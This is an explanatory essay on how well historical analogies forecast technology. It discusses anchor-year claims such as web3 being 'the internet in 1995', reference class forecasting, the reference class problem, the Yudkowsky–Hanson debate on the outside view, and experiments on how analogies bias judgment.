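# How well historical analogies have predicted technology

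## What it means to forecast a technology from a past one

A historical analogy is a past case that a forecaster uses as a guide to how a present case will go. In technology forecasting, the present case, called the *target*, is a new machine, product or network, and the forecaster compares it to an older one whose history they know. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces technology forecasting as a structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance, and counts analogy among the standard methods. Analogies are also common in investors' essays and conference talks, often in the form of an *anchor year*, a past year that the speaker or writer says the present corresponds to. A familiar example is "This is the internet in 1995," which people now also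 say of artificial intelligence.

In May 2022 a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied that same year to web3, a name for internet services built on blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly). The argument in a16z crypto's *Introducing the 2022 State of Crypto Report* (2022) breaks down into four steps:

1. *Pick a past case.* The firm chose the early commercial internet.
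2. *Match the present to a point on that case's course.* It estimated that Ethereum, a leading blockchain, had between 7 million and 50 million active users, and judged that this put web3 at about 1995.
3. *Carry the later course over.* The internet reached 1 billion users by 2005, ten years after the anchor year.
4. *Read off a date or a size.* Web3 could reach 1 billion users by 2031.

The choice of the internet as the analogy largely determines the forecast here. Most new products never come near a billion users, so a forecaster who starts from one that did has assumed a rare outcome before looking at any data on the technology being forecast.

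The match to a single year is less precise than it looks. The firm's estimate of users spans a factor of seven, and the internet grew so fast in the 1990s that the low and high ends would match different years. The chart in a16z crypto's *State of Crypto 2022* also compares internet users with Ethereum addresses, and one person can hold many addresses. The trade site Cloud Wars counted 180 million addresses, assumed the number would keep growing at the current rate, and forecast a billion users by about 2026, five years sooner than the date a16z crypto forecast.

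Forecasters can also keep choosing nearly the same past year for comparison as time passes. In a16z's *Why Bitcoin Matters* (2014), Marc Andreessen, who runs the parent firm with Ben Horowitz, compared Bitcoin in 2014 to the internet in 1993. At a conference that spring, he compared it to the internet in 1994, according to CoinDesk's *Andreessen at CoinSummit*. If Bitcoin had developed at the same rate as the internet, it would have reached the equivalent of 2001 or 2002 by the time the firm compared web3 to the internet in 1995. Bitcoin and web3 are different, so the comparisons don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the choice of year does little to constrain the speaker.

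### One case, several cases, or a whole class

A forecaster can rely on a single analogy, average several, or use a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose whole spread of outcomes informs the forecast. *Beware the ‘inside view’* gives an example from the 1970s of how far the answers can differ. Kahneman had assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year's work, he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years.

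Suppose the team had thought of only one earlier group, which took seven years. Its forecast would have been seven years, with no hint of how far off that might be. Averaging the groups that finished would have given eight or nine years, which is steadier but still leaves out the groups that gave up. The reference class yields a different kind of answer: a 40% chance of no textbook at all, and otherwise seven to ten years. (The team carried on and finished eight years later. Nobody ever used the book.)

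One intermediate method is *structured analogies*, which Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the target, and match each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance. Under one such rule, the forecast is the outcome of the case that the experts rated most similar, so it can rest on a single analogy even when the experts list many. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compares using a full reference class with using the few analogies that a decision maker already knows, and also tests a hybrid called similarity-based forecasting.

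In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky built a general account of forecasting around this contrast. They separated *singular* information, about the case at hand, from *distributional* information, about how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who reasons from the details of the case takes what they later called the *inside view*, and one who starts from the outcomes of similar cases takes the *outside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

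Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People who think through a plan item by item tend to miss this combined risk.

Kahneman and Tversky did not tell forecasters to discard what they know about the case. They proposed a five-step correction:

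1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated.
2. Establish the average and the spread of outcomes in that class.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such details usually predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect).
5. Pull the estimate toward the class average, keeping only the fraction ρ of the distance between them.

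In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a particular manuscript to sell 12,000. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. This implies a rough correlation between his predictions and outcomes, ρ, of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The range around the forecast should shrink much less than intuition suggests. Under standard statistical assumptions, its width is √(1 − ρ²) times the width for the class, so a forecaster whose predictions correlate 0.4 with outcomes can justify a range only 8% narrower than the range for the class.

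An expert might object that this procedure will almost never predict the exceptional outcomes that people most want to know about in technology. Kahneman and Tversky accept the point but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many ordinary ones as exceptional. They also conceded that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically, and Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in the textbook episode a fluke that proves nothing.

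The method's first step, finding a class of comparable past cases, is difficult for technology. Kahneman and Tversky gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as an example of a nearly unique problem, with few or no comparable outcomes to draw on. Their partial remedy was to forecast a different quantity. For example, two unlike development projects may be comparable in the percentage by which they overran their budgets, even if their costs are hard to compare. Flyvbjerg, who turned the idea into a working tool for transport projects, also warns in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

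An anchor-year claim appeals to history, as an outside view does, but it rests on a single case and so has no spread of outcomes. People nevertheless use the term "outside view" loosely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists several practices now called outside views, including trend extrapolation, and adds that a true reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than a loose analogy does.

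### Trends and experts

*Trend extrapolation* assumes that a technology will keep changing at its own measured past rate. In its simplest form, the cost after t years is today's cost multiplied by e^(μt), where μ is the yearly rate of change and is negative when costs fall. Farmer and Lafond report in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about $0.39 by 2020.

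The remaining methods rely on human judgment. In *unaided judgment*, an expert answers from intuition, as Kahneman's colleagues did on their slips of paper. In *expert elicitation*, an analyst uses a formal procedure to get numerical forecasts from specialists, usually with ranges. For example, the analyst might ask a publisher for a range of sales for a new textbook, say 3,000 to 25,000 copies, with a one in a hundred chance that sales fall below it and the same chance that they exceed it.

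The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed for US Air Force forecasting, is a way to question a group without letting its loudest member dominate. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organizers send back a summary, participants may revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is complete. The median answer usually becomes the group's forecast. In a 1964 RAND study, for example, participants listed scientific breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Some researchers object that the push for consensus suppresses valuable minority views.

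These methods overlap a good deal. Extending a trend also assumes that the future will resemble the past, in this case the target's own past, which is why the National Research Council classes analogy as a form of extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond extrapolate the cost of solar modules, then put a range around the forecast based on how far the same simple method missed for 53 technologies, which amounts to using a reference class of earlier forecasts. They conclude that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts often think of past cases without being asked, and structured analogies depend on experts to supply and rate the cases. Makridakis, in *Forecasting*, uses extrapolated trends alongside a comparison with the industrial revolution, and even a16z crypto gave its 2031 date on the condition that "the trendlines continue".

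So a test of "analogy against experts" or "analogy against trends" can compare forecasts by the main source of their numbers, but it seldom compares pure methods.

### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of error in forecasting a quantity is *percentage error*, which is the actual value minus the forecast, divided by the forecast. Flyvbjerg reports average errors in cost forecasts of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Errors from poor data should fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel, so averages this far above zero suggest bias. But percentage error gives more weight to underestimates than to overestimates. A forecast of a third of the true cost has an error of 200%, while a forecast of three times the true cost has an error of −67%. Because technology costs can change many times over, Farmer and Lafond use logarithms, which give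 these two errors the same size.

Forecasts that choose among distinct outcomes are scored by the *share of correct calls*. Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and guessing would have done nearly as well. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that a good record may only reflect easy questions, and that a fair assessment needs a baseline such as random guessing or a simple continuation of the trend.

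Stated ranges make it possible to test *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. If a forecaster gives many ranges with 98% confidence, the truth should fall outside about 2% of them. Kahneman and Tversky report that in experiments it typically fell outside more than 25%. Weather forecasters were a notable exception, which they credit to repetition and prompt feedback, neither of which is available to people who forecast a technology decades ahead.

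Waiting decades for results is impractical, so many researchers use a *hindcast*, a forecast made using only data available at some past date and then compared with what happened. Hindcasts work well for a mechanical rule like Farmer and Lafond's. They are harder to run fairly for analogies, because an analyst who picks the past case today already knows which technologies succeeded, and that knowledge may influence the choice.

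These measures apply only to forecasts that give a date and a quantity, or at least a clearly defined event. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes the 1964 forecast true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

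Many anchor-year claims are vaguer still. Andreessen's 1993 comparison implies that Bitcoin will matter a great deal, but not when or by what measure. Blockworks' *Where is Satoshi's Nobel Prize?* (2025) quotes another 2014 remark, in which he said that in 20 years people would talk about Bitcoin the way they talked about the internet in 2014. This gives a date but nothing to measure. The web3 forecast of a billion users by 2031 is more specific, but it would be easier to judge if the firm had said how likely it thought the outcome was and how it would count users, which it admits is hard.

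The vagueness is not always a failing, because many analogies are not meant as forecasts. Some are meant to explain. The investor Chris Dixon likened bitcoins to early internet domain names, which gives a newcomer something familiar to start from. Others are meant to persuade. In the web3 passage, the firm tells readers that they are "still early" and urges them to keep building. The firm also discloses that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in cryptocurrencies. CoinDesk's *Marc Andreessen Explains Why 2014 Will be the Year of Bitcoin* noted the firm's heavy investment in Bitcoin startups when discussing the earlier essay, and remarked that such broad analogies "tend to work both ways". A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and a sentence written to persuade can still contain a checkable prediction, such as the 2031 figure.

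## Why the choice of comparison can decide the forecast

The forecast of a billion web3 users by 2031 depends on treating web3 as a new internet. But web3 is also a payment system and a set of financial assets that people buy hoping to resell, and each description gives it different precedents. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another, and the rules of probability do not determine which class's frequency to use.

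Here is an invented example. A company starts selling a battery that stores a home's solar power, and an investor wants to know how likely it is that half of all households will own one within 20 years. The investor looks at three sets of 20 older products:

| Class | Why the battery belongs in it | Products that reached half of households in 20 years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | It uses the same kind of cells as phones and laptops | 14 of 20 | 70% |
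| Large appliances | It is a costly purchase that lasts for years | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Heating and building equipment | An electrician has to install it, often during a renovation | 1 of 20 | 5% |

All three descriptions of the battery are accurate. The investor can count every product correctly and still arrive at anything from 5% to 70%.

Forecasters can't always limit the comparison to products in all three classes, which should resemble the battery most, because there may not be any. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo where 99% of spectators got in without paying. The share was 10% among former Boy Scouts and 33% among Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so the class that fits him best contains nobody else. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the most specific class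 with reliable data, but this doesn't settle whether to compare Alfred with the Scouts or the Canadians, because neither group is a subset of the other.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability. People usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class, but he argues that it also affects the view that probability is a personal degree of belief. An investor who takes that view still has to decide which of the three frequencies, if any, should guide the belief.

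The problem is easier for people who make many forecasts of the same kind. Suppose one hospital model gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of readmission and another gives them a 10% chance. If about 100 of them come back, the first model is wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that whenever two models disagree substantially about a sizable share of cases, the outcomes will count against at least one of them. Their result doesn't help with a single forecast, and someone forecasting the home battery has only one market to observe.

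### Averaging cases and picking one

A simple model shows how much the choice of precedent can matter even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose the target and the past cases are independent draws from the same bell curve, with standard deviation s. If the forecast is the average of n past cases, its typical (root-mean-square) error is s√(1 + 1/n). The 1 comes from the target's own unpredictability, and the 1/n from which cases happened to be averaged.

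The typical error is 1.41s with one case, 1.10s with five, and 1.02s with twenty. If s is ten years, going from one case to five cuts the error from about 14 years to 11, and adding fifteen more cuts it by less than a year. The error never falls below s, however many cases are added. Data on past product sales show much the same pattern of diminishing gains.

Suppose the forecaster looks at all the cases and uses only the most favorable one, such as the product that spread fastest. This shifts the forecast by an average of 1.16s with five cases to choose from and 1.54s with ten.

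| Past cases available | Typical error, averaging them all | Average shift, picking the most favorable | Typical error, picking the most favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41s | 0 | 1.41s |
| 5 | 1.10s | 1.16s | 1.67s |
| 10 | 1.05s | 1.54s | 1.93s |
| 20 | 1.02s | 1.87s | 2.18s |

Knowing more history helps a forecaster who averages past cases but hurts one who picks a single case. If an enthusiast picks the fastest of ten cases and a skeptic picks the slowest, their forecasts will differ by about 3.1s on average, or 31 years if s is ten years, even though both cite real precedents. Both can be honest, since each may believe the case they picked is the most relevant.

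### Few close cases or many loose ones

Some precedents are more relevant than others, so forecasters have a legitimate reason to be selective. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer will die within a year. No past customer is identical to her, so the insurer must accept looser matches to get enough data. It can loosen the match in many ways, and these give different answers.

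The model can include this trade-off through a term d, the difference between the average outcome in a class and the outcome one should expect for the target. This difference arises when the class contains the wrong kind of case. The typical error is then √(s²(1 + 1/n) + d²). Three perfectly matched cases (d = 0) give an error of 1.15s. Fifty loosely matched cases give a smaller error only if d is below about 0.56s. If d is as large as s, they do no better than a single well-matched case.

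Adding more loose cases shrinks the 1/n term but doesn't change d. The forecaster can't measure d from the class, because d depends on how the target differs from the class. To estimate d, the investor would have to consider how electricians and renovations slow battery sales, the kind of detail an outside view is supposed to set aside. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* similarly argues that choosing a class requires a prior idea of similarity, so if that choice is subjective, the outside view starts to look like an inside view too.

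A forecaster can sometimes combine a close case with the average of a large class. Suppose the class average is well known and has an error of s, and one past case resembles the target so closely that their outcomes have a correlation of ρ. Using that case alone gives an error of s√(2(1 − ρ)), which is smaller than s only if ρ is above 0.5. Combining the two with Kahneman and Tversky's correction, using the similar case in place of the intuitive estimate, gives an error of s√(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.6, the lone case has an error of 0.89s and the combination 0.80s. In practice the forecaster has to guess ρ, and someone who has just thought of a striking analogy may well guess too high.

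### "Reference class tennis"

People have long argued, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, about whether to trust an outside view when it is unclear which reference class to use. The main participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The debate began with the question of when advanced AI would arrive, but most of the arguments apply to any new technology.

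Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. He accepted Kahneman's example of a team writing a curriculum because the right class, other such teams, was obvious. When the class isn't obvious, he argued, people who already have an answer in mind will be biased in choosing which cases are relevant. Hanson (2005), in a reply with the same title, had suggested that for events that seem to have no precedent, one could take past predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, and count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess what such a count would show before choosing the class, and asked why he hadn't chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

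Yudkowsky later called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its own preferred class. He used the phrase in a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous taw (2009). He gave a fairly charitable explanation, that people's beliefs come partly from intuition and they try to share an intuition by pointing to cases that look similar to them. Another commenter gave the example of meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless and most carnivorous predators are not, so whether the bear seems safe depends on the class chosen. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, which would make that class even safer than land mammals, and proposed "animals bigger than me" instead.

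Yudkowsky also argued more generally that the outside view weakens as the target departs from its precedents. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Plato argues that death must lead back to life, since sleep leads back to waking. His opponent replies that life might equally be like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Yudkowsky takes having many plausible reference classes to choose from as a sign that none of them will predict well. He argues that past outcomes are the better guide for repeated tasks such as Christmas shopping, whereas in engineering people understand the parts well enough to predict a machine unlike any before it. For new and poorly understood processes, he allows that neither approach may work.

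There are some good replies to Plato. One is that if people are allowed to argue about which class applies, every manager of a late software project will say the project belongs with those that finished on time. Another is that a poor estimate from loosely similar precedents may still be the best one available.

In 2005 Hanson defended the outside view by arguing that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, and he cited simple statistical models that outperform expert intuition. In *Parsing The Parable*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responded to the dialogue by granting that uncertainty makes outside views less useful. He added that it does the same to inside views, since anyone building a detailed model of an unfamiliar process also has to choose what to include. He therefore saw no general rule that favors inside views when uncertainty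 is high. But in an earlier discussion on the blog, he had agreed that the inside view should add information for anyone who can resist relying on it too much.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came somewhat closer in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Yudkowsky accepts in the post that when a student has repeatedly planned to finish homework ten days early and finished one day early, a forecaster can reasonably disregard the student's reasons for expecting a different result this time. He rejects doing the same when the past cases differ from the target more than they differ from each other. Hanson denied that he wanted to end the discussion, and said that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He proposed that each side name the general concepts its forecast relies on and compare how well those concepts had worked in the past. Yudkowsky preferred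 to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much they imply about the new case.

In the model's terms, Yudkowsky argues that d can be large and that nobody knows how large. Hanson argues that detailed reasoning has its own errors, which may be larger still. Both can be right, so the open question is which error grows faster as a technology becomes less familiar. The statistical models Hanson cited don't settle this, and neither does success at forecasting one's own homework, because both involve repeated tasks with many past outcomes to learn from. A technology forecast that looks 20 years ahead is much further from its precedents, and evidence from repeated tasks is of little use for estimating how much accuracy is lost over that extra distance.

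### The proposal to drop the term

In a 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people used the term "outside view" too loosely and should stop using it. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. Other uses amounted to deferring to experts or rejecting a claim because it sounded weird.

His main worry was that these habits gain credibility from research that never tested them. Studies showing that people plan better when they look up past completion times provide little evidence about whether a strange-sounding technology will fail. He didn't object to reference classes or to most of the other practices on his list. But he wanted people to name the practice they were using, which prompts listeners to ask which reference class they chose and why.

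Some readers who later reviewed the essay disagreed. One argued that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and that asking a speaker to be more specific would be enough. Another kept using "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. A milder suggestion was to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind the investor with the home battery that there are three.

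Kokotajlo's proposal would make it easier to see what a forecaster has done, but forecasters would be just as free to choose their reference class. "My reference class is consumer electronics" is a clearer claim than "on the outside view, this will sell", but the forecaster could still have picked that class because it gives the answer they wanted.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to choose the reference class before looking at the outcomes. The post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* argues that the problem goes away only when people agree on the classes in advance, as they can for the costs of public projects. In the model, a forecaster who commits to one of five equally relevant cases before seeing any outcomes has a typical error of 1.41s and no bias. A forecaster who sees the outcomes first and picks the most favorable case has a typical error of 1.67s and a bias of 1.16s.

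Hindsight interferes with choosing comparisons for technology, as it does with hindcasts, because everyone knows what became of the internet. A forecaster can do better by first setting a rule for selecting cases, such as every communications device sold to American households since 1900, and then including every case that fits, even the failures. The forecaster still has some freedom in writing the rule, since a different starting year would give a different list.

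Another safeguard is to use several classes and report the results from all of them. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised comparing the statistics of more than one class. He said that if they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. For the battery, reporting 5%, 30% and 70% shows the investor that the answer depends mostly on which kind of product a battery is. Averaging them to 35% would hide that. Agreement can also mislead, because classes often share members. If three classes of 20 products have 15 in common, they are closer to one class than to three.

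Forecasters can also narrow the choice by working out beforehand which similarities matter. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes past projects comparable. They identified six key properties from the answers and used data on 52 real projects to test the accuracy of reference class forecasting. Project managers can learn which similarities matter by comparing finished projects, but someone forecasting the first product of its kind has much less evidence to work from.

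The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a randomized trial of a one-hour training module. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the module taught the outside view along with probabilistic reasoning, ways to avoid biases and other material. The trial therefore can't show how much the outside view contributed, or whether any particular way of choosing a class helped. The project's success does suggest that forecasters can do well even when they are free to choose a class, since any political question also belongs to many classes. But its forecasters answered questions that resolved soon enough for the tournament to score them.

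Neither the project study nor the training trial isolates how committing to a class in advance, or reporting several, affects forecasts of new technologies. In the 2009 discussion, Hanson proposed testing this more directly by collecting a history of disputed topics, recording what each style of analysis implied at the time, and checking which styles were right. Whoever coded the old forecasts would have to decide which class each forecaster used without being influenced by the known outcomes.

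## How people choose comparisons, and how often they pick the convenient one

Picking the most favorable of several past cases makes a forecast much less accurate, but this matters in practice only if people choose comparisons that way. A forecaster can also end up with a convenient precedent without looking for one, because the case is famous or recent or because someone else suggested it. Psychologists have studied these less deliberate choices far more than cherry-picking, mostly by giving people a comparison and measuring how it changes their judgment.

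### Irrelevant details can suggest a comparison

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave 42 political science undergraduates different versions of an imaginary international crisis and asked them how to resolve it. The versions differed only in details that had no bearing on the right policy. In one, refugees fled in boxcars, as in the Second World War, and in another they fled in small boats, as people had from Vietnam. Students whose version hinted at the Second World War were more likely to recommend direct military intervention.

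Gilovich saw a similar effect among football experts. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Experience did not prevent the effect, but the groups were small and included no foreign policy experts.

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) looked for such effects in predictions about real events. In two of its four studies, participants read that the Allies had helped cause the Second World War, either by treating Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or by giving in to Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read a news article, supposedly for a separate study, that described the US as either uncompromising or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated how likely Iran was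 to use its nuclear program for weapons. If the lesson carried over, people who had read about Munich would worry more about a conciliatory deal, and people who had read about Versailles would worry more about a harsh one.

Across all four studies, with 1,282 participants, the historical lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shift was 0.24 standard deviations among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, but the plausible range for that figure includes zero if the true effect varies from study to study.

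These results suggest that a comparison supplied by someone else matters less to people who already know the subject. They are compatible with Gilovich's findings, because his students knew nothing about the crisis beyond what he told them. If the same pattern holds for technology, an anchor-year claim will influence newcomers most.

### The first analogy is hard to dislodge

Bolton (2003), in *Stickier priors* (*Journal of Marketing Research*), tested whether people can correct for an analogy by thinking about the other side. In one experiment, 125 students imagined managing new products at a snack company that had developed an ingredient to make flavors stronger. Tasters slightly preferred snacks with the ingredient, and the company's researchers wanted to add it to every snack.

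The students spent three minutes listing reasons the change could succeed and three minutes listing reasons it could fail. Half began with success and half with failure, and everyone did an unrelated task between the two lists. Some students got a hint with their first list only, and others got one with each list. The hint for success was Diet Coke, and the hint for failure was New Coke, the 1985 reformulation that Coca-Cola's customers rejected.

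Without hints, the order of the lists had no detectable effect on how the students rated the product. When only the first list came with an analogy, the ratings leaned toward that analogy, even though the students then listed reasons against it. Adding a second analogy didn't remove the effect. Students who started with Diet Coke still rated the product more favorably than those who started with New Coke, although both groups had considered the same two cases. The order of the two analogies accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, which is between a small effect (1%) and a medium one (5%) by the convention Bolton uses.

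Bolton then repeated the test with 141 experienced players of a business simulation, nearly half of them MBA or executive MBA students. They had to decide whether a fictional company should launch a second brand. Everyone received the same marketing plan, financial reports and test-market data, but the project's code name was "Diet Coke" for one group and "New Coke" for the other. The Diet Coke group was more confident in the launch and more likely to recommend it.

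Bolton next asked everyone to write down what they knew about both real products, and to judge the launch again. This widened the gap. The share of the variation in confidence explained by the code name rose from about 2% to about 20%. Most of the change came from the New Coke group, which lost confidence, while the Diet Coke group's confidence stayed about the same. Writing about New Coke may have made some players notice for the first time what their project's name implied.

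The gap didn't widen on every measure. After the second round, the groups' forecasts of the new brand's market share no longer differed significantly. Both forecasts were too high compared with the simulation's true values, but the New Coke group had lowered its forecast more. Thinking about a failure may therefore have made that group's forecast more accurate, which Bolton considers worth testing. Her experiments measure how far an arbitrary hint moves people's judgments, and a hint can sometimes make those judgments more accurate.

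Another of her experiments suggests that people can partly avoid this problem by breaking a forecast into parts before they settle on an overall answer. Ninety-two students forecast sales of a device that warns parents when a child wanders off. Some were told that the company's only earlier product, a radon test, had won 2% of its market, and others were told 50%. The radon test's market share influenced students who made an overall estimate first, even if they then worked through separate questions, such as what share of parents would consider buying a monitor. It had no detectable effect on students who went straight to the separate questions. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and some students may have been reacting to the percentage itself rather than the analogy.

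Bolton's participants had only minutes to think about a comparison she had given them. Someone forecasting a technology can choose the comparison and may have months to think about it, which allows more time both to find its flaws and to elaborate on it. Bolton's experiments on internet shopping and electronic books, both fairly new at the time, were closer to technology forecasting, but she had students write stories about the future instead of giving them analogies. On internet shopping, writing a story of success or failure continued to influence students even after they wrote the opposite story.

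### Explaining a match makes it seem closer

Asking forecasters to justify their comparisons may not help. In Bolton's experiment on electronic books, students who had imagined the product succeeding became more optimistic when they expected to defend their views to "senior management".

Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, studied justification more directly. They asked students to rate how well pairs of stories matched, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk offers him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The researchers paired it with stories that resembled it in different ways, including these two:

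- *A superficial match.* An eagle gives a hunter feathers and gets the same promise, but he later kills her with a bolt that carries them.
- *A true analogy.* A country offers to sell computers to a neighbor that has attacked it, and the neighbor promises never to attack again.

Before rating each pair, some students wrote down their reasons. Others solved a crossword puzzle or, in the second experiment, rated the pair immediately. Those who wrote reasons gave ratings that were 0.85 standard deviations higher in the first experiment (72 students) and 0.60 higher in the second (128 students). They mostly listed similarities, averaging about 46 similarities and 7 differences each over the 12 pairs in the first experiment.

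Writing reasons also seemed to make students slightly worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. In the second experiment, it raised the average rating of superficial matches from about 2.9 to 3.5, while the rating of true analogies stayed close to 3.9. This loss of discrimination was statistically significant only in that experiment. Sieck and colleagues suggest that people find shared characters and objects easier to describe than a shared chain of cause and effect, and so give them more weight.

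Because the researchers chose the pairs, the experiments can't show which comparisons the students would have picked for themselves. But someone who writes an essay on why this year is like 1995 is doing much the same thing as the students who wrote reasons, and may become more convinced while writing it. With web3, it is easier to point out that the early internet also had a few million users and plenty of doubters than to explain what made the internet grow after 1995 and whether web3 has it too.

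### How officials chose their precedents

Most of the evidence on how people choose analogies outside the laboratory comes from foreign policy, where historians can read decision-makers' private papers. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the historical comparisons behind the 1965 US decisions on Vietnam in his book *Analogies at War*. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) describes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while considering large-scale intervention: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson disregarded the warnings.

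Johnson had no audience to persuade when he wrote that note, so he probably believed the comparison. Khong adds that officials also used the Munich analogy in internal discussions before the US fought in Korea. He says it appeals to Americans because it fits their image of their country as a power that acts in time, reflects their concern for credibility, and rests on the unproven assumption that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938. This assumption lets officials treat the outcome they predict as part of the history.

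Technology analogies usually rest on firmer facts. Nobody disputes, for example, that the internet grew after 1995. But people can disagree about why it grew, and a forecaster who expects a new technology to follow the same course is assuming that the same causes are at work.

Other scholars describe officials as careless rather than calculating. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) summarize two classic books on the subject in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*. Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to be misled by analogies because they use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it is relevant. Robert Jervis found in 1976 that policymakers don't examine a variety of analogies before choosing the one that seems most helpful. Officials are especially likely to cite events from their own lives and careers.

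People sometimes take a comparison from a book they have read. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* notes that Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War influenced President Kennedy's approach to the Cuban Missile Crisis. In all these accounts, people use the precedents they happen to know, which may or may not favor what they already wanted to do.

### How common is cherry-picking?

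Nobody appears to have counted how often forecasters choose an analogy to fit a conclusion they already hold, in technology or in any other field. A count would require knowing what each forecaster believed before choosing and which other cases they considered and dropped. Published forecasts rarely include either. Andreessen's comparisons of Bitcoin to the internet of 1993 and 1994, for example, would look the same whether he picked the internet to promote an investment or because he found the two similar.

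*Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) comes closest to measuring how often people pick the convenient comparison. It examined whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected the decisions members of Congress made about Iraq during the 1991 Persian Gulf crisis. It concluded that ideology and party determined the members' positions, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify those positions afterward.

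Members of Congress had unusually strong reasons to find supporting precedents because they were debating a war in public along party lines. If technology forecasters behaved the same way, they would choose most of their analogies to fit conclusions they had already reached. An investor who promotes a technology may have similar reasons to do so, but an analyst with no stake in the answer may not.

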